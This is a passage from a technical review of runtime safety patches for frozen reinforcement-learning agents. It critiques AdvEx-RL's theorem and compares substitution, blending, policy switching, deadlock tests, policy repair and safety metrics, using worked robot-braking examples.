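where the sum runs over all actions a. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if the policies are identical and large if P often chooses actions that Q almost never chooses. Over a whole run, the environment's own transition probabilities cancel out, which leaves the average of log π_safe(a|s) − log π_adv(a|s) over the states and actions that the safe policy produces.

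Rahman and colleagues train the safe policy from varied starting states, including dangerous ones it would never reach by itself. They generate a demonstration run with the adversary, the task policy or random actions, then let the safe policy act from each state in that run and train it on the results.

### The theorem and a counterexample

Rahman and colleagues support this method with a theorem: increasing the KL divergence between any policy and the adversary reduces the probability of a run that violates safety. They make three assumptions:

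1. If a safe state has an unsafe neighbour, some available action has a positive probability of leading there.
2. The adversary has explored enough to be optimal, so its critic can measure the expected cost of any run.
3. Every state has at least one safe neighbour that the agent can reach.

In this example, a single decision has three possible actions. Two cause a crash, at a cost of 1, and the third is safe. The adversary chooses the first harmful action with probability 0.98 and each of the other two actions with probability 0.01. The table compares policies that always choose the same action. Its last two columns concern the critic term, explained below.

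| Action always chosen | Cost | Divergence from adversary (nats) | Divergence minus cost | Objective as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 1 | 0.02 | −0.98 | −1.02 |
| Second harmful action | 1 | 4.61 | 3.61 | −5.61 |
| Safe action | 0 | 4.61 | 4.61 | −4.61 |

A policy that switches from the first harmful action to the second raises its divergence from 0.02 to 4.61 nats and still crashes every time. The divergence can't distinguish the second harmful action from the safe one, because it measures only how rarely the adversary chooses an action, and a rarely chosen action can still be harmful.

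Assuming an optimal adversary is meant to rule this out. Under the objective with the entropy bonus, the ideal adversary chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q_adv/α). Two equally harmful actions are then equally likely, for example 0.495 each, with 0.01 left for the safe action. Always choosing the same harmful action now gives a divergence of 0.70 nats, compared with 4.61 for always choosing the safe one. In a single decision like this one, the policy that diverges most from an ideal adversary does choose the least dangerous action.

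Even so, the theorem is false as stated, because increasing the divergence does not always help. Against the same ideal adversary, a policy that picks each of the two harmful actions 40% of the time and the safe action 20% of the time has a divergence of 0.43 nats and crashes 80% of the time. A policy that always picks the first harmful action has a higher divergence of 0.70 nats but always crashes. Stopping training before the divergence reaches its maximum could therefore leave the safe policy worse than it was earlier in training.

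The published proof doesn't close this gap. It equates a policy's expected cost, up to a constant factor, with minus its divergence from the adversary, D_KL(π′‖π_adv). But the expression it derives this from equals minus D_KL(π_adv‖π′), with the policies swapped, and the two divergences can differ enormously. For the policy that always takes the safe action, D_KL(π′‖π_adv) is 4.61 nats and D_KL(π_adv‖π′) is infinite. Rahman and colleagues also cite Pinsker's inequality as an upper bound on the divergence, but it gives a lower bound.

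### Whether exploration and the critic close the gap

A trained adversary is also unlikely to be ideal. Rahman and colleagues train theirs with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that usually represents a policy in each state as a single bell curve over actions. Such a curve can't give high probability to two opposite actions and low probability to the ones between them.

Suppose an agent in a narrow corridor chooses a sideways speed between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right), and either extreme hits a wall. The adversary has learned to hit the left wall, and its speeds follow a normal distribution with mean −0.8 and standard deviation 0.2. Its log probability density is 8 nats below the peak at 0 (no sideways movement) and 40.5 nats below at 1. A safe policy that differs from the adversary as much as possible would therefore steer into the right wall.

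More exploration would not solve this if the adversary can express only one direction at a time. Exploration may also be incomplete in a maze. An adversary that crashes into the first wall ends the episode, so it never visits the corridors beyond unless some episodes start there.

Rahman and colleagues add a second critic, Q_est, to deal with actions that are unusual but dangerous. It estimates the cost of an action if the safe policy chooses the next action and the adversary takes over after that. Subtracting this estimate from the training objective favours states in which even an adversary would struggle to cause a crash. This is a sensible aim for a patch, since the task policy may still be under attack when it regains control.

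In the three-action example, the critic term breaks the tie by subtracting 1 from the second harmful action's score, leaving 3.61 compared with 4.61 for the safe action. However, the printed formula gives log π_adv the opposite sign from the one it has in the divergence, so it favours the adversary's most likely action, the first harmful one. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes a policy that differs from the adversary.

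Even with the sign corrected, the divergence term can outweigh the critic term. If the critic estimates only cost, and a violation has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, its estimates for two actions differ by at most 1. The divergence term outweighs that difference whenever the adversary is more than about 2.7 times as likely to choose the safe action as the harmful one. In the corridor, the divergence term favors steering right over standing still by 32.5 nats, so a penalty of 1 makes no difference. A developer could give the critic term more weight, but the printed objective has no coefficient for it.

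AdvEx-RL may still produce good safe policies. When only one obstacle is nearby, avoiding the adversary's preferred direction usually means moving away from the obstacle. Rahman and colleagues' agents did well in tests under attack, but the theorem adds little support for that result.

### Whether every state has a safe neighbour

Patching would be almost trivial if the assumption that every state has a safe neighbour held in the strong sense, meaning that some action always led to a safe state. The agent could pick such an action at every step and never crash. Every state would be recoverable, and the trigger could wait until the last step before a collision.

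The assumption fails for a machine with momentum. A robot moving at 2 m/s, 0.1 m from the wall, will hit it in the next step because it travels 0.195 m even under full braking. At the same speed 1.9 m from the wall, the robot still has a safe neighbour because the next step won't bring it to the wall, but it can no longer stop in time.

The formal version of the assumption is even weaker and doesn't guarantee a rescue. It requires only an action with a positive probability of reaching a safe state, so an action that leads to a crash 99% of the time would qualify. The strong version is nearly true for a point that can stop immediately in open space, and AdvEx-RL's navigation tasks are close to that case.

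### SQRL and the limits of the word "patch"

Shefin and colleagues list SQRL, short for safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning, as one of their patching techniques. Its inventors, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, designed it to make further training safer. It works in two phases:

1. In an environment where failures do little harm, the agent learns a simple task and a risk critic together. A mask removes any action whose estimated risk exceeds the threshold, and the critic learns from runs under that mask.
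2. The agent then learns the real task. The mask stays on, and the training objective gains a penalty for risky actions, whose weight training adjusts automatically.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 m/s and then at 0.4 m/s. While learning the faster speed, it fell in about 5% of episodes. An agent without the critic fell about three times as often.

SQRL's second phase changes the weights of the policy that does the task, so SQRL is not a patch in the sense used here. It also has no second policy. Shefin and colleagues describe the agent they tested as "SQRL-trained". When that agent does worse than one patched with AdvEx-RL, the cause may be a difference between their task policies, so the comparison can't show which safe policy is better.

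The mask alone could serve as a patch. Srinivasan and colleagues argue in an appendix that it works on a policy trained separately from the critic, as long as the policy gives some probability to a safe action. Their software samples several actions from the policy, discards the risky ones and chooses among the rest. If none is safe enough, it takes the least risky. The task policy must therefore already be able to produce the safe behaviour. If a robot's policy always holds its speed, every sample is the same and the mask can't make the robot brake.

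The guarantee for the mask also requires a nearly perfect critic and a safe neighbour, though Srinivasan and colleagues assume a safe neighbour only for safe states. The robot 0.1 m from the wall violates even this weaker assumption, because it counts as safe until it crashes. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) compares SQRL's critic with the true safe region for a double integrator, which, like the robot, is controlled through its acceleration. The critic correctly identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold.

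### The case for a separate safe policy

The strongest practical argument for training the safe policy separately is that it can be reused. A policy trained only to avoid walls can protect any task policy on the same machine. Luo and colleagues tested how far this extends to machines whose behaviour has changed, such as a walking robot with a disabled joint. They trained a risk critic on recordings from many variants of each simulated machine, then adapted it to a new variant with 10 to 100 times less data. This cut violations by up to half compared with earlier methods.

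Reusing a safe policy still has limits. Luo and colleagues trained the recovery policy on data from the new variant, and kept updating it and the critic to suit the new task policy. AdvEx-RL may train the safe policy on runs of the task policy. If the operator later installs a task policy that drives faster, the robot may enter states that were not in the safe policy's training data.

Training the safe policy separately, with no task to perform, also avoids the conflict between reward and safety during training. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that methods which train a single policy for both were sensitive to the weight given to the safety penalty. When a simulated hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped the cube less often than an agent without safety training but performed the task less well. The developer must still balance task performance against safety when the patch runs, by choosing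 a threshold that determines how often the safe policy takes over.

Another claimed advantage is that people can understand an agent more easily when they know which policy is acting. Rahman and colleagues showed 41 people diagrams of their agent's behaviour, and about 73% correctly answered a question on how the safe policy protects the agent. The study did not test a jointly trained agent for comparison.

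Shefin and colleagues ran a study with 270 people, 30 for each combination of agent and type of explanation. With the full explanations, which combine a diagram of the agent's behaviour with risk estimates, people answered 81.1% of questions correctly for AdvEx-RL, 78.9% for Recovery RL and 72.2% for SQRL. With 30 people answering three questions each, the nine-point gap between the highest and lowest scores could easily be due to chance. When people saw only the diagram, they scored 40.2% for Recovery RL and 73.3% for SQRL, the opposite of what the claim predicts.

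Participants also judged whether the patched or the unpatched agent was safer. With the full explanations, 70% chose correctly for AdvEx-RL and 83% for SQRL. The study gives little evidence that a separate safe policy by itself makes an agent easier to understand. The benefit to engineers is more convincing, since they can start the safe policy in thousands of dangerous states and count its failures without running the task.

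### The case against

A separate safe policy trained only on cost gets no training signal about the task. If a robot can avoid an obstacle equally well by turning towards its goal or away from it, this training does not favour the useful turn. The policy may also learn to stay in a corner because that is safest. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that when SQRL had to fall back on the least risky action, the robot typically steadied itself but could earn little reward for the rest of the episode.

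Joint training can also change how the agent does the task. Srinivasan and colleagues built a simulated world in which a narrow bridge between two lava pits leads straight to the goal, and random disturbances can push the agent off. Their agent crossed the bridge with a risk threshold of 0.2, but took the longer route around the pits when the threshold was 0.05.

Lowering the patch's threshold would not make an agent trained to cross the bridge take another route. The task policy would keep heading for the bridge, the trigger would fire at the edge, and the safe policy, which has no information about other routes, would pull the agent back. A developer could teach the safe policy where the goal is, but would then have to retrain it whenever the goal changed.

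## Replacing actions, blending them and handing control back

The agent at the lava bridge may never finish its task, depending on how the patch combines the two policies' actions and when it returns control.

### Five ways to combine two policies

The patches described so far use substitution, meaning the safe policy's action replaces the task policy's when the trigger fires. A patch can also compute an action from both policies' proposals. The table compares these options when the robot is 2.1 m from the wall and moving at 2 m/s, so it has to brake now. The safe policy outputs −1 m/s² as before, but the task policy now outputs +1 m/s². In each case, the patch applies the same rule at every step from there on.

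| Method | Rule | Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed at the wall (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | a_safe whenever the trigger fires | −1 | 0 |
| Weighted average | w · a_safe + (1 − w) · a_task, with w = 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Random choice | a_safe with probability 0.5, otherwise a_task | −1 or +1 | about 2 |
| Product of distributions | multiply the probabilities that the two policies give to each action | −0.6 on average | 1.2 |
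| Smallest correction | the allowed action closest to a_task | about −0.5, then −1 | 0 |

The equal average doesn't brake at all, because the two requests cancel out. It does little better against the original task policy, which only holds its speed. The robot then brakes at 0.5 m/s² and needs

2² / (2 × 0.5) = 4 m

to stop, so from 2.1 m it hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s. Steering has the same problem. If one policy swerves left around an obstacle and the other swerves equally hard to the right, their average drives straight into it, although either swerve would have been safe. A patch that blends must therefore test the blended action, because two safe proposals can produce an unsafe mixture.

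Averaging works worse when an attacker controls the task policy. If accelerations can range from −1 to +1, the attacker can always make the task policy output +1. When the safer policy outputs −1 and has weight w, the average then brakes at only 2w − 1. Guaranteeing half braking requires a weight of 0.75, and guaranteeing full braking requires a weight of 1, which is substitution.

Choosing between two actions at random avoids averaging them within one step, but their effects still average out over many steps. When the task policy holds its speed, the robot brakes in about half of its steps and needs 4.1 m to stop on average (standard deviation about 0.8 m). In front of an obstacle, choosing left or right at random works only if the patch keeps its choice until the robot has passed. If it chooses again every 0.1 s, the robot zigzags towards the obstacle.

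The smallest correction changes the task policy's action only as much as safety requires. At 2.1 m, the robot can brake at about 0.5 m/s² for one step and still stop in time. After that, it has no distance to spare and must brake fully, stopping exactly at the wall. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) cites two earlier versions of this idea. One takes the limit from a barrier certificate, a function that marks out a safe region, and the other from model predictive control. Either way, the developer needs a model or an accurate critic to determine which actions are allowed. The method also uses up the 0.1 m of spare distance that substitution would have left.

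### Multiplying the two policies

A network that controls a continuous quantity such as acceleration usually outputs a bell curve, described by a mean and a variance. Multiplying two bell curves gives a third, whose mean lies closer to the narrower of the two. Hossain, Basher and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained*, use this product to adapt a policy that nobody may change. In the notation used here, the combined policy is proportional to

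π_task^α · π_safe^(1−α),

where α is the weight of the frozen task policy, between 0 and 1.

Suppose that the task policy's curve has a mean of +1 and a variance of 1, and the safe policy's a mean of −1 and a variance of 0.25. Each mean counts in proportion to its weight divided by its variance. With α = 0.5, the combined mean is

(0.5 × 1/1 − 0.5 × 1/0.25) / (0.5/1 + 0.5/0.25) = −1.5 / 2.5 = −0.6.

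The safe policy gets four times the weight of the task policy because its variance is a quarter as large. The robot now brakes, but at 0.6 m/s² it needs 3.3 m to stop. If the patch samples from the combined distribution instead of using its mean, about 17% of the samples speed the robot up. With α = 0.8, the two policies' actions cancel out again.

This method uses each policy's variance to decide how much to trust it, but a policy with low variance can still be wrong. If the task policy had come out of training with a variance of 0.01, the combined mean at α = 0.5 would be +0.92, and the robot would accelerate toward the wall.

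When the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, the product can also never select an action that has zero probability under the task policy. Hossain and colleagues count this as a safeguard because they trust the frozen policy. For a patch it is a defect, because a task policy that never brakes would prevent the safe policy from braking.

Choosing from a finite list of actions helps when the two policies would steer around an obstacle on opposite sides. Suppose the task policy gives 80% to left and 10% each to straight ahead and right, and the safe policy has left and right reversed. Multiplying the square roots of their probabilities, which weights the policies equally, and rescaling to 100% gives about 42.5% each to left and right and 15% to straight ahead. If the policies are instead bell curves of equal width, one centred on left and the other on right, their product is centred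 on straight ahead, towards the obstacle.

### The identity between weights and penalties

Another way to adapt a frozen policy is to look for a new policy π that prefers what the second policy prefers but pays a penalty for leaving the frozen one. It minimises

E_π[ −log π_safe(a|s) ] + β D_KL(π‖π_task),

where D_KL is the divergence introduced with AdvEx-RL and β sets the size of the penalty. Hossain and colleagues point out that for bell curves the two approaches give the same mean action if

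β = α / (1 − α).

A weight of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, and a weight of 0.9 to a penalty of 9. In the robot example, a penalty of 1 again gives a mean of −0.6. A developer whose policy always takes the mean action therefore gains nothing by trying both methods.

The two curves differ in width. Hossain and colleagues state that the product's variance is larger by a factor of 1 + β, but minimising the expression above gives a factor of 1 + 1/β. At β = 1 both factors are 2, while at β = 9 they are 10 and 1.1. The error doesn't affect their experiments, which use the mean action, but it would affect anyone who samples actions instead.

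The experiments used simulated running and hopping machines. The second policy represented a new goal unrelated to safety, such as more speed or less effort. Over 12 combinations of machine and goal, the best blend beat the frozen policy in four, tied with it in five and did worse in three. These counts slightly overstate how well the method did, because the comparison used whichever setting had scored best in each case.

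They then damaged the second policy on purpose. The frozen policy alone scored about 1,411, averaged over machines and goals.

| State of the second policy | Second policy alone | Equal average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully trained | 200 | 753 | 1,110 |
| Noise added to its parameters | 194 | 362 | 640 |
| Random | 86 | 164 | 1,500 |

The product clearly degrades less than the average. Hossain and colleagues explain that a damaged policy tends to have a wide curve, so it has little effect on the product. They describe the result as staying close to the frozen policy. That description fits the random case but not the noisy one, where the product lost more than half of the frozen policy's score.

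In a patch, the frozen policy is the less trusted one. It may be faulty or under attack, so a rule that stays close to it preserves the fault.

Blending all the time can also ruin a policy that works. With frozen policies trained partly on expert recordings, the blend did worse than the frozen policy in at least eight of nine cases at every weight tested. A simulated two-legged walker scored 4,920 with the frozen policy alone, but with blending at α = 0.9 it scored 78 and its runs ended early. Even if two policies can each walk, blending their actions can make the machine fall. A patch that blends only when its trigger fires would at least leave normal walking unchanged.

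### When blending is better

Blending works well when the patch can start early. Suppose the robot detects the wall from 4 m away. With substitution, it drives on at 2 m/s for another 2 m, then brakes fully and stops at the wall after three seconds in total. With an equal blend of holding speed and braking, it slows at a steady 0.5 m/s² and stops at the wall after four seconds. The gentler stop may be worth the extra second for a robot that carries passengers or open containers.

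The other good reason to blend is that the trigger may be uncertain. In the earlier example, each false alarm slowed the robot by 0.1 m/s, so 20 of them brought it to a halt. If the trigger instead outputs a 20% chance of danger and the patch sets w to 0.2, each false alarm slows the robot by 0.02 m/s, and it takes 100 to stop it. But if the danger is real, the robot needs 10 m to stop when braking at 0.2 m/s². So w has to rise as the robot approaches the wall, and reach 1 while there is still room to stop with full braking.

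A developer can get both benefits by blending early and substituting only at the last moment. The patch can run the check from model predictive shielding on the blended action, and substitute the safe policy's action if, in simulation, the safe policy fails to recover after the blended one. Goodall and Belardinelli's guarantee still applies, because it holds for any task policy and the blend can be treated as one.

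### Learning the weight state by state

Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, let a neural network choose the weight. Their method, RL-AR, has three parts:

1. The safe policy is a planner. It uses an estimated model of the system and accepts only plans whose predicted states stay within safety limits.
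2. The task policy is a network that starts untrained and learns by soft actor-critic while the system runs.
3. A "focus module" outputs a weight w(s) for each state, and the system carries out w(s) · a_safe + (1 − w(s)) · a_task.

The weight starts close to 1 in every state, so the planner has almost full control at first. Training then moves each weight towards the value that gives the highest estimated return. In states that the agent has rarely visited, the weight changes little and the planner keeps most of the control.

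Tian and colleagues tested RL-AR on two simulations of blood glucose control, a chemical reactor, and a pole balanced on a cart. They counted how many of the first 100 training episodes ended in a safety failure, averaged over five runs. RL-AR had no failures on any of the four systems. Soft actor-critic alone failed in 19 to 99 episodes, depending on the system. A method that adds a learned correction to the planner's action, without a weight to limit the correction, failed in about four to eight.

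The planner alone also had no failures, so the experiment shows that blending preserved the planner's safety while the task policy learned. After training, RL-AR performed better than the planner on all four systems. It matched the unprotected learner on the pole and beat it on the other three.

The method depends on the planner's model. In one glucose simulation, Tian and colleagues varied how quickly insulin leaves the blood and how quickly its effect fades. Failures appeared only when both rates were at most three eighths of the values in the model, and the planner caused all of them. The system recovered once the task policy had learned enough to correct the planner's mistakes. In a patch, the task policy is frozen, so it could not learn to correct them.

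RL-AR also differs from a patch in its aim. Tian and colleagues prove that if the task policy becomes optimal, the best weight for the safe policy is 0, so successful training phases the safe policy out. The remaining task policy is safe only if the reward penalizes every violation heavily enough. In the simpler glucose task, the reward drops to −100,000 when the glucose level leaves its permitted range.

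A developer could freeze the task policy and train only the focus module. This would still offer little protection against an attacker, because the module's only input is the state. It gives the same weight whether the task policy proposes holding its speed or accelerating into the wall. A module for a patch should also take the proposed action as an input, as a risk critic does.

### Choosing among several policies under a cost limit

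Blending is unnecessary if the patch has several complete policies to choose from. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, in *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train at least two policies on the same recordings, one for the highest reward and one for the lowest cost, and optionally others in between. An operator can then change the permitted total cost, κ, without retraining. At each step, the agent

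1. collects one proposed action from each policy,
2. keeps the actions for which Q_cost(s, a) plus the cost so far is at most κ,
3. carries out the remaining action with the highest estimated reward, or the one with the lowest estimated cost if none remains.

Q_cost assumes that the lowest-cost policy takes over after the proposed action, so it is the same kind of critic as Goodall and Belardinelli's, but its limit applies to the whole episode. If κ is 20, an action with an estimated future cost of 8 passes at the start of the episode but fails once the agent has incurred a cost of 15. Such a budget suits battery use or minor contacts, but not crashes, because even one crash is too many.

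Chemingui and colleagues tested the method on 38 simulated tasks, using two policies and three cost limits for each. The better of their two versions kept its average cost within the limit in 34 tasks, compared with 19 for the only competing method that could also change its limit without retraining. At the tightest limits tested, those numbers fell to 18 and 11. A task counted as safe if the average cost was within the limit, so individual episodes could still exceed it.

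They also prove a bound on the expected total cost, assuming Q_cost is perfectly accurate. If the limit κ is achievable, the expected cost exceeds it by at most ε times the number of remaining steps, where ε measures how much chance can change the lowest achievable cost in a single step. With ε = 0.01 and 1,000 steps left, the excess could be as much as 10. In an environment without randomness, ε is zero and the bound is κ.

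The policies share most of one neural network, which improved the overall results but made the fallback less cautious. In one version of the method, a separately trained lowest-cost policy had a cost near zero in a simulated driving task. With the shared network, its cost was about 20, equal to the strictest limit used for that task in the main comparison. That may be a good tradeoff for an agent that is allowed some cost, but a patch needs a fallback with as little cost as possible, which is a reason to train the fallback separately.

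The selection rule would work with a frozen task policy, because it needs only that policy's proposed action. Q_cost would not need refitting either, because it predicts future cost under the fallback policy.

### Returning control

In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This is safe if the baseline can run the plant indefinitely, but a safe policy that ignores the task would never finish it. In AdvEx-RL, Rahman and colleagues use the simplest alternative. They apply the trigger's threshold at every step and return control to the task policy as soon as its proposed action scores below that threshold.

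With a single threshold, control can alternate very quickly. Suppose the robot enters an area with a speed limit of 1 m/s. The task policy always outputs an acceleration of +1 m/s² and the safe policy −1 m/s². At 1.0 m/s, the next step would bring the robot to 1.1 m/s, so the trigger fires and the safe policy slows it to 0.9 m/s. The task policy's action is then allowed again and brings the robot back to 1.0 m/s. The safe policy takes over five times a second, and the robot shakes as it alternates between full acceleration and full braking, averaging 0.95 m/s.

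Engineers can prevent this with separate thresholds for taking control and handing it back. If control returns only when the speed falls to 0.5 m/s, the robot brakes for five steps and accelerates for five. The safe policy now takes over once a second, but the average speed drops to 0.75 m/s. Requiring the safe policy to keep control for at least five steps has the same effect here.

The equal average also works in this case. At the speed limit, +1 and −1 cancel out, and the robot holds 1.0 m/s without shaking. The smallest correction gives the same result, and would still do so if the task policy commanded a different acceleration.

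With a risk critic, the two thresholds are levels of estimated risk. For example, the trigger might fire above 0.3 and return control below 0.1. With γ_risk = 0.8, if a crash is certain, the trigger still fires five steps before it, but control returns only when the crash is at least 11 steps away.

The minimum holding time must apply only to the safe policy. If the trigger had to wait five steps after each return of control, a robot moving at 2 m/s would travel 1 m before the safe policy could take over again.

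Frequent switching also harms performance. Zhou and colleagues bound the loss with a theorem that assumes the task policy was the best possible for its task. In their notation, H is the last step of a run, each step has a performance penalty between 0 and 1, and ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities that the safety controller intervenes in at least one, two and three states. The expected extra penalty is then at most

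ε₁ H + ε₂ (H − 1) + ε₃ H (H − 1) / 2.

They conclude that the loss can grow with the square of H when several interventions are likely. However, the total penalty for a run from step 0 to step 100 can't exceed 101, and if 10% of such runs had three or more interventions, the last term of the bound alone would be 495. The bound is valid but far too loose to show quadratic growth. Their driving test is better evidence that switching does harm.

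### Deadlock

Slower switching doesn't help an agent that keeps returning to the same danger. Suppose the robot's goal is behind the wall. The task policy drives the robot at the wall, the safe policy stops it and backs it away, and the cycle repeats. Wider thresholds only make the robot back up further each time. Rahman and colleagues describe this deadlock as a side effect of having two policies, and say an attack or a weakness in the task policy may cause it. They add that it can be useful, since it may keep an expensive robot safe until somebody rescues it.

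To find out how often this happens, they ran 100,000 test episodes in their three navigation environments, with an adversary interfering with the agent's actions at rates from 0 to 100%. They looked 20 steps ahead for cycles, using a detector that Ye and colleagues had designed for multi-agent pathfinding, and found none with either AdvEx-RL or the methods they compared it with.

The detector found no loops in 100,000 episodes. This is strong evidence that the loops it can recognise are rare, with a frequency below about 3 in 100,000 at 95% confidence, at least in these environments. But such a test could miss several kinds of deadlock.

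The detector's most obvious limitation is that it misses loops longer than 20 steps. The wall robot covers at most 4 m in 20 steps at 2 m/s, so if it backed up by more than 2 m each time, a complete cycle would take too long to detect. Noise also makes loops harder to detect, because the agents move in continuous space with random disturbances and almost never return to exactly the same position. A detector therefore needs a tolerance for how close a return must be, and if that tolerance is too strict, it finds no loops.

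An agent can also stall without switching back and forth between policies. Once the wall robot has stopped, its task policy outputs an action that holds the current speed, which is now zero. This action passes the trigger's check, so control returns to the task policy and the robot never moves again. Counting episodes that time out would catch both this case and the long loops, but it would also include agents that were just slow.

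The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because only one of the seven other methods, Recovery RL, has a separate safe policy. The other six could not have got stuck between two policies. The environments were also mostly open space. A maze with dead ends or the narrow lava bridge would be a harder test, because the route to the goal passes through states where the trigger fires.

A frozen task policy won't learn to escape a deadlock, so something else has to end the cycle of takeovers. The patch could count takeovers in the same small area and call an operator after the third, or hand control to a planner that has the goal's location.

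### Retraining on the interventions

Every intervention also records what the agent should have done. Zhou and colleagues use these records to retrain the task policy until it rarely needs the safety controller. They need access to the network's weights, but not to its original training data. This goes beyond patching because it repairs the policy itself, but it starts from a patch that is already running.

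Their safety controller first simulates the task policy for a fixed number of steps. If it predicts a violation, it searches for any sequence of actions that would be safe after the proposed one. If it finds none, it replaces the proposed action. The basic repair then works as follows:

1. Run the task policy and the safety controller together and record every state and the action carried out.
2. Train the task policy to imitate all the actions recorded so far, including the safety controller's.
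3. Repeat until the safety controller no longer intervenes.

This teaches the policy to be safe, but also to copy the safety controller's clumsiness. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second stage, in which an optimiser adjusts the recorded runs to match the original policy's behaviour as closely as possible while keeping them safe. The policy trains on the adjusted runs, then goes through the basic repair again. This cycle repeats until the policy stops getting closer to the original.

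In one test, a simulated car had to climb a hill without exceeding a speed limit at the top. The original policy took 83.8 steps on average but broke the limit. The car took 89.3 steps after the basic repair and 84.9 after the full repair. The fully repaired policy kept to the limit in all runs without any intervention.

A second test used a driving simulator. A car controlled by a policy trained to drive at 8 m/s entered a roundabout with a patch of ice and slid out of its lane. The safety rule required the car to return to its lane within five seconds.

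| Policy on the icy roundabout | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from lane centre (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy alone (breaks the rule) | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
| Original policy with safety controller | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Basic repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Full repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

After the basic repair, the car met the rule, but at one point it slowed to 1.2 m/s, which could cause a different accident on a real roundabout. The full repair removed most of that slowdown. Zhou and colleagues then took the ice away and ran both repaired policies again. The car with the basic repair still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly left its lane, while the car with the full repair stayed in the middle.

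Retraining also solved a timing problem. The simulated car needed a new action every 0.03 s, but the safety controller, a planner, took 0.39 s on average to compute one. A simulation can be paused for that long, but a real car would have missed 13 decisions. The neural network needed only 0.0003 s, so retraining transferred the planner's behavior to a policy fast enough to drive the car.

However, the evidence that a repaired policy no longer needs the safety controller is limited. In the driving test, each round of the repair collected ten runs. Even if the safety controller stays idle in ten independent runs, it could be needed in up to 26% of future runs, at 95% confidence. An operator would want to keep it running after the repair, but on this car it would first have to become at least 13 times faster.

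## Measuring safety and task success after a patch

Developers have to measure both how safe a patched agent is and how much of its task it still completes. A patch that brakes at every step would prevent every collision with the wall and get a perfect safety score, but the robot would never reach its destination. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) warns that a carelessly designed shield can make a learning agent too conservative. A frozen agent has a similar problem if its trigger fires too often.

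### The two scores from AdvEx-RL

Rahman and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an episode can end: the agent reaches its goal, violates a safety constraint, or runs out of time after T_max steps. They score safety as

Safety(%) = 100 × F / T_max if the agent violates a constraint, and 100 otherwise,

where F is the number of steps before the violation. Another score combines safety with progress:

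Success-Safety(%) = (D − D_max) / (D_min − D_max) × Safety(%).

D is the agent's straight-line distance from the goal, measured here at the end of the episode. D_max is the greatest possible distance, and D_min is the distance at which the agent counts as having arrived. The fraction therefore rises from 0 at D_max to 1 at D_min. Shefin and colleagues use both scores to test their patches.

The table applies the formulas to five episodes with T_max = 100, D_max = 100 and D_min = 4.

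| Episode | Final distance | Safety | Success-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Never moves from its start | 100 | 100% | 0% |
| Stops safely on the way | 52 | 100% | 50% |
| Crashes at step 80 | 10 | 80% | 75% |
| Crashes at step 40 | 10 | 40% | 37.5% |

For the safe stop, the fraction is (52 − 100) / (4 − 100) = 0.5, so the combined score is 50%. For the crash at step 80, the fraction is (10 − 100) / (4 − 100) = 0.9375, so the combined score is 0.9375 × 80% = 75%. The crash scores higher, but most operators would prefer the safe stop because they can send somebody to fetch a stranded robot.

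The formulas also give higher scores to later crashes. A patch that only slowed the robot down, so that it crashed at step 80 instead of step 40, would double both scores without preventing any crashes. The ranking also depends on the time limit. If T_max were 200, the crash at step 80 would score 37.5% and rank below the safe stop, even though the robot's behavior would be the same.

Averaging over episodes makes the safety score harder to interpret. An average of 75% could mean that a quarter of the episodes ended in an immediate crash and the rest were safe, or that every episode ended in a crash three quarters of the way through.

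The distance fraction can misrepresent task success. An agent that starts at distance 52 and never moves scores 50%. In a maze, an agent stuck in a dead end right behind the goal scores almost 100%, because the formula does not account for the wall between them. The fraction is also not capped at 100%, so an agent that stops exactly on the goal scores 100/96, or about 104%. This may explain why Rahman and colleagues reported a minimum of over 80% for Success-Safety but only "over 75%" for Safety. If the fraction were capped, the combined score could not be higher than the safety score.

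### Counting violations and finished tasks

A clearer report would give the violation rate (the share of episodes with at least one violation), the success rate (the share in which the agent reaches its goal safely), and the timeout rate (the share that run out of time without a violation). A patched agent with 3% violations, 85% successes and 12% timeouts is mostly safe but sometimes gets stuck, which a single combined score would not show.

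Developers have to decide in advance what counts as a violation. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, tested a mobile factory robot for collisions with a simulated worker. They didn't count collisions in which the worker walked into the stationary robot or ran into the moving robot from behind, because neither indicates a fault in the robot. That is reasonable for their purpose, but it lets a patch avoid violations by stopping the robot in the worker's path.

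Whether crashes are counted per step or per trip also affects the comparison. Suppose that an unpatched robot takes 50 steps per trip and a patched one takes 100, and that both crash on 2% of trips. In 10,000 steps, the unpatched robot makes 200 trips and crashes four times, while the patched robot makes 100 trips and crashes twice. The patch halves the crash rate per step, but a customer who needs 200 deliveries can expect four crashes with either robot.

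Researchers often report average return (the total reward) and average total cost instead. If each violation adds 1 to the cost and ends the episode, the average cost equals the violation rate. If episodes continue after a violation, the two can differ widely, because ten violations add the same total cost whether they occur in ten episodes or in one. Return can mislead when violations end episodes early. If an agent loses a point for every step until it reaches its goal, an agent that crashes at step 5 gets a higher return than one that arrives safely at step 60.

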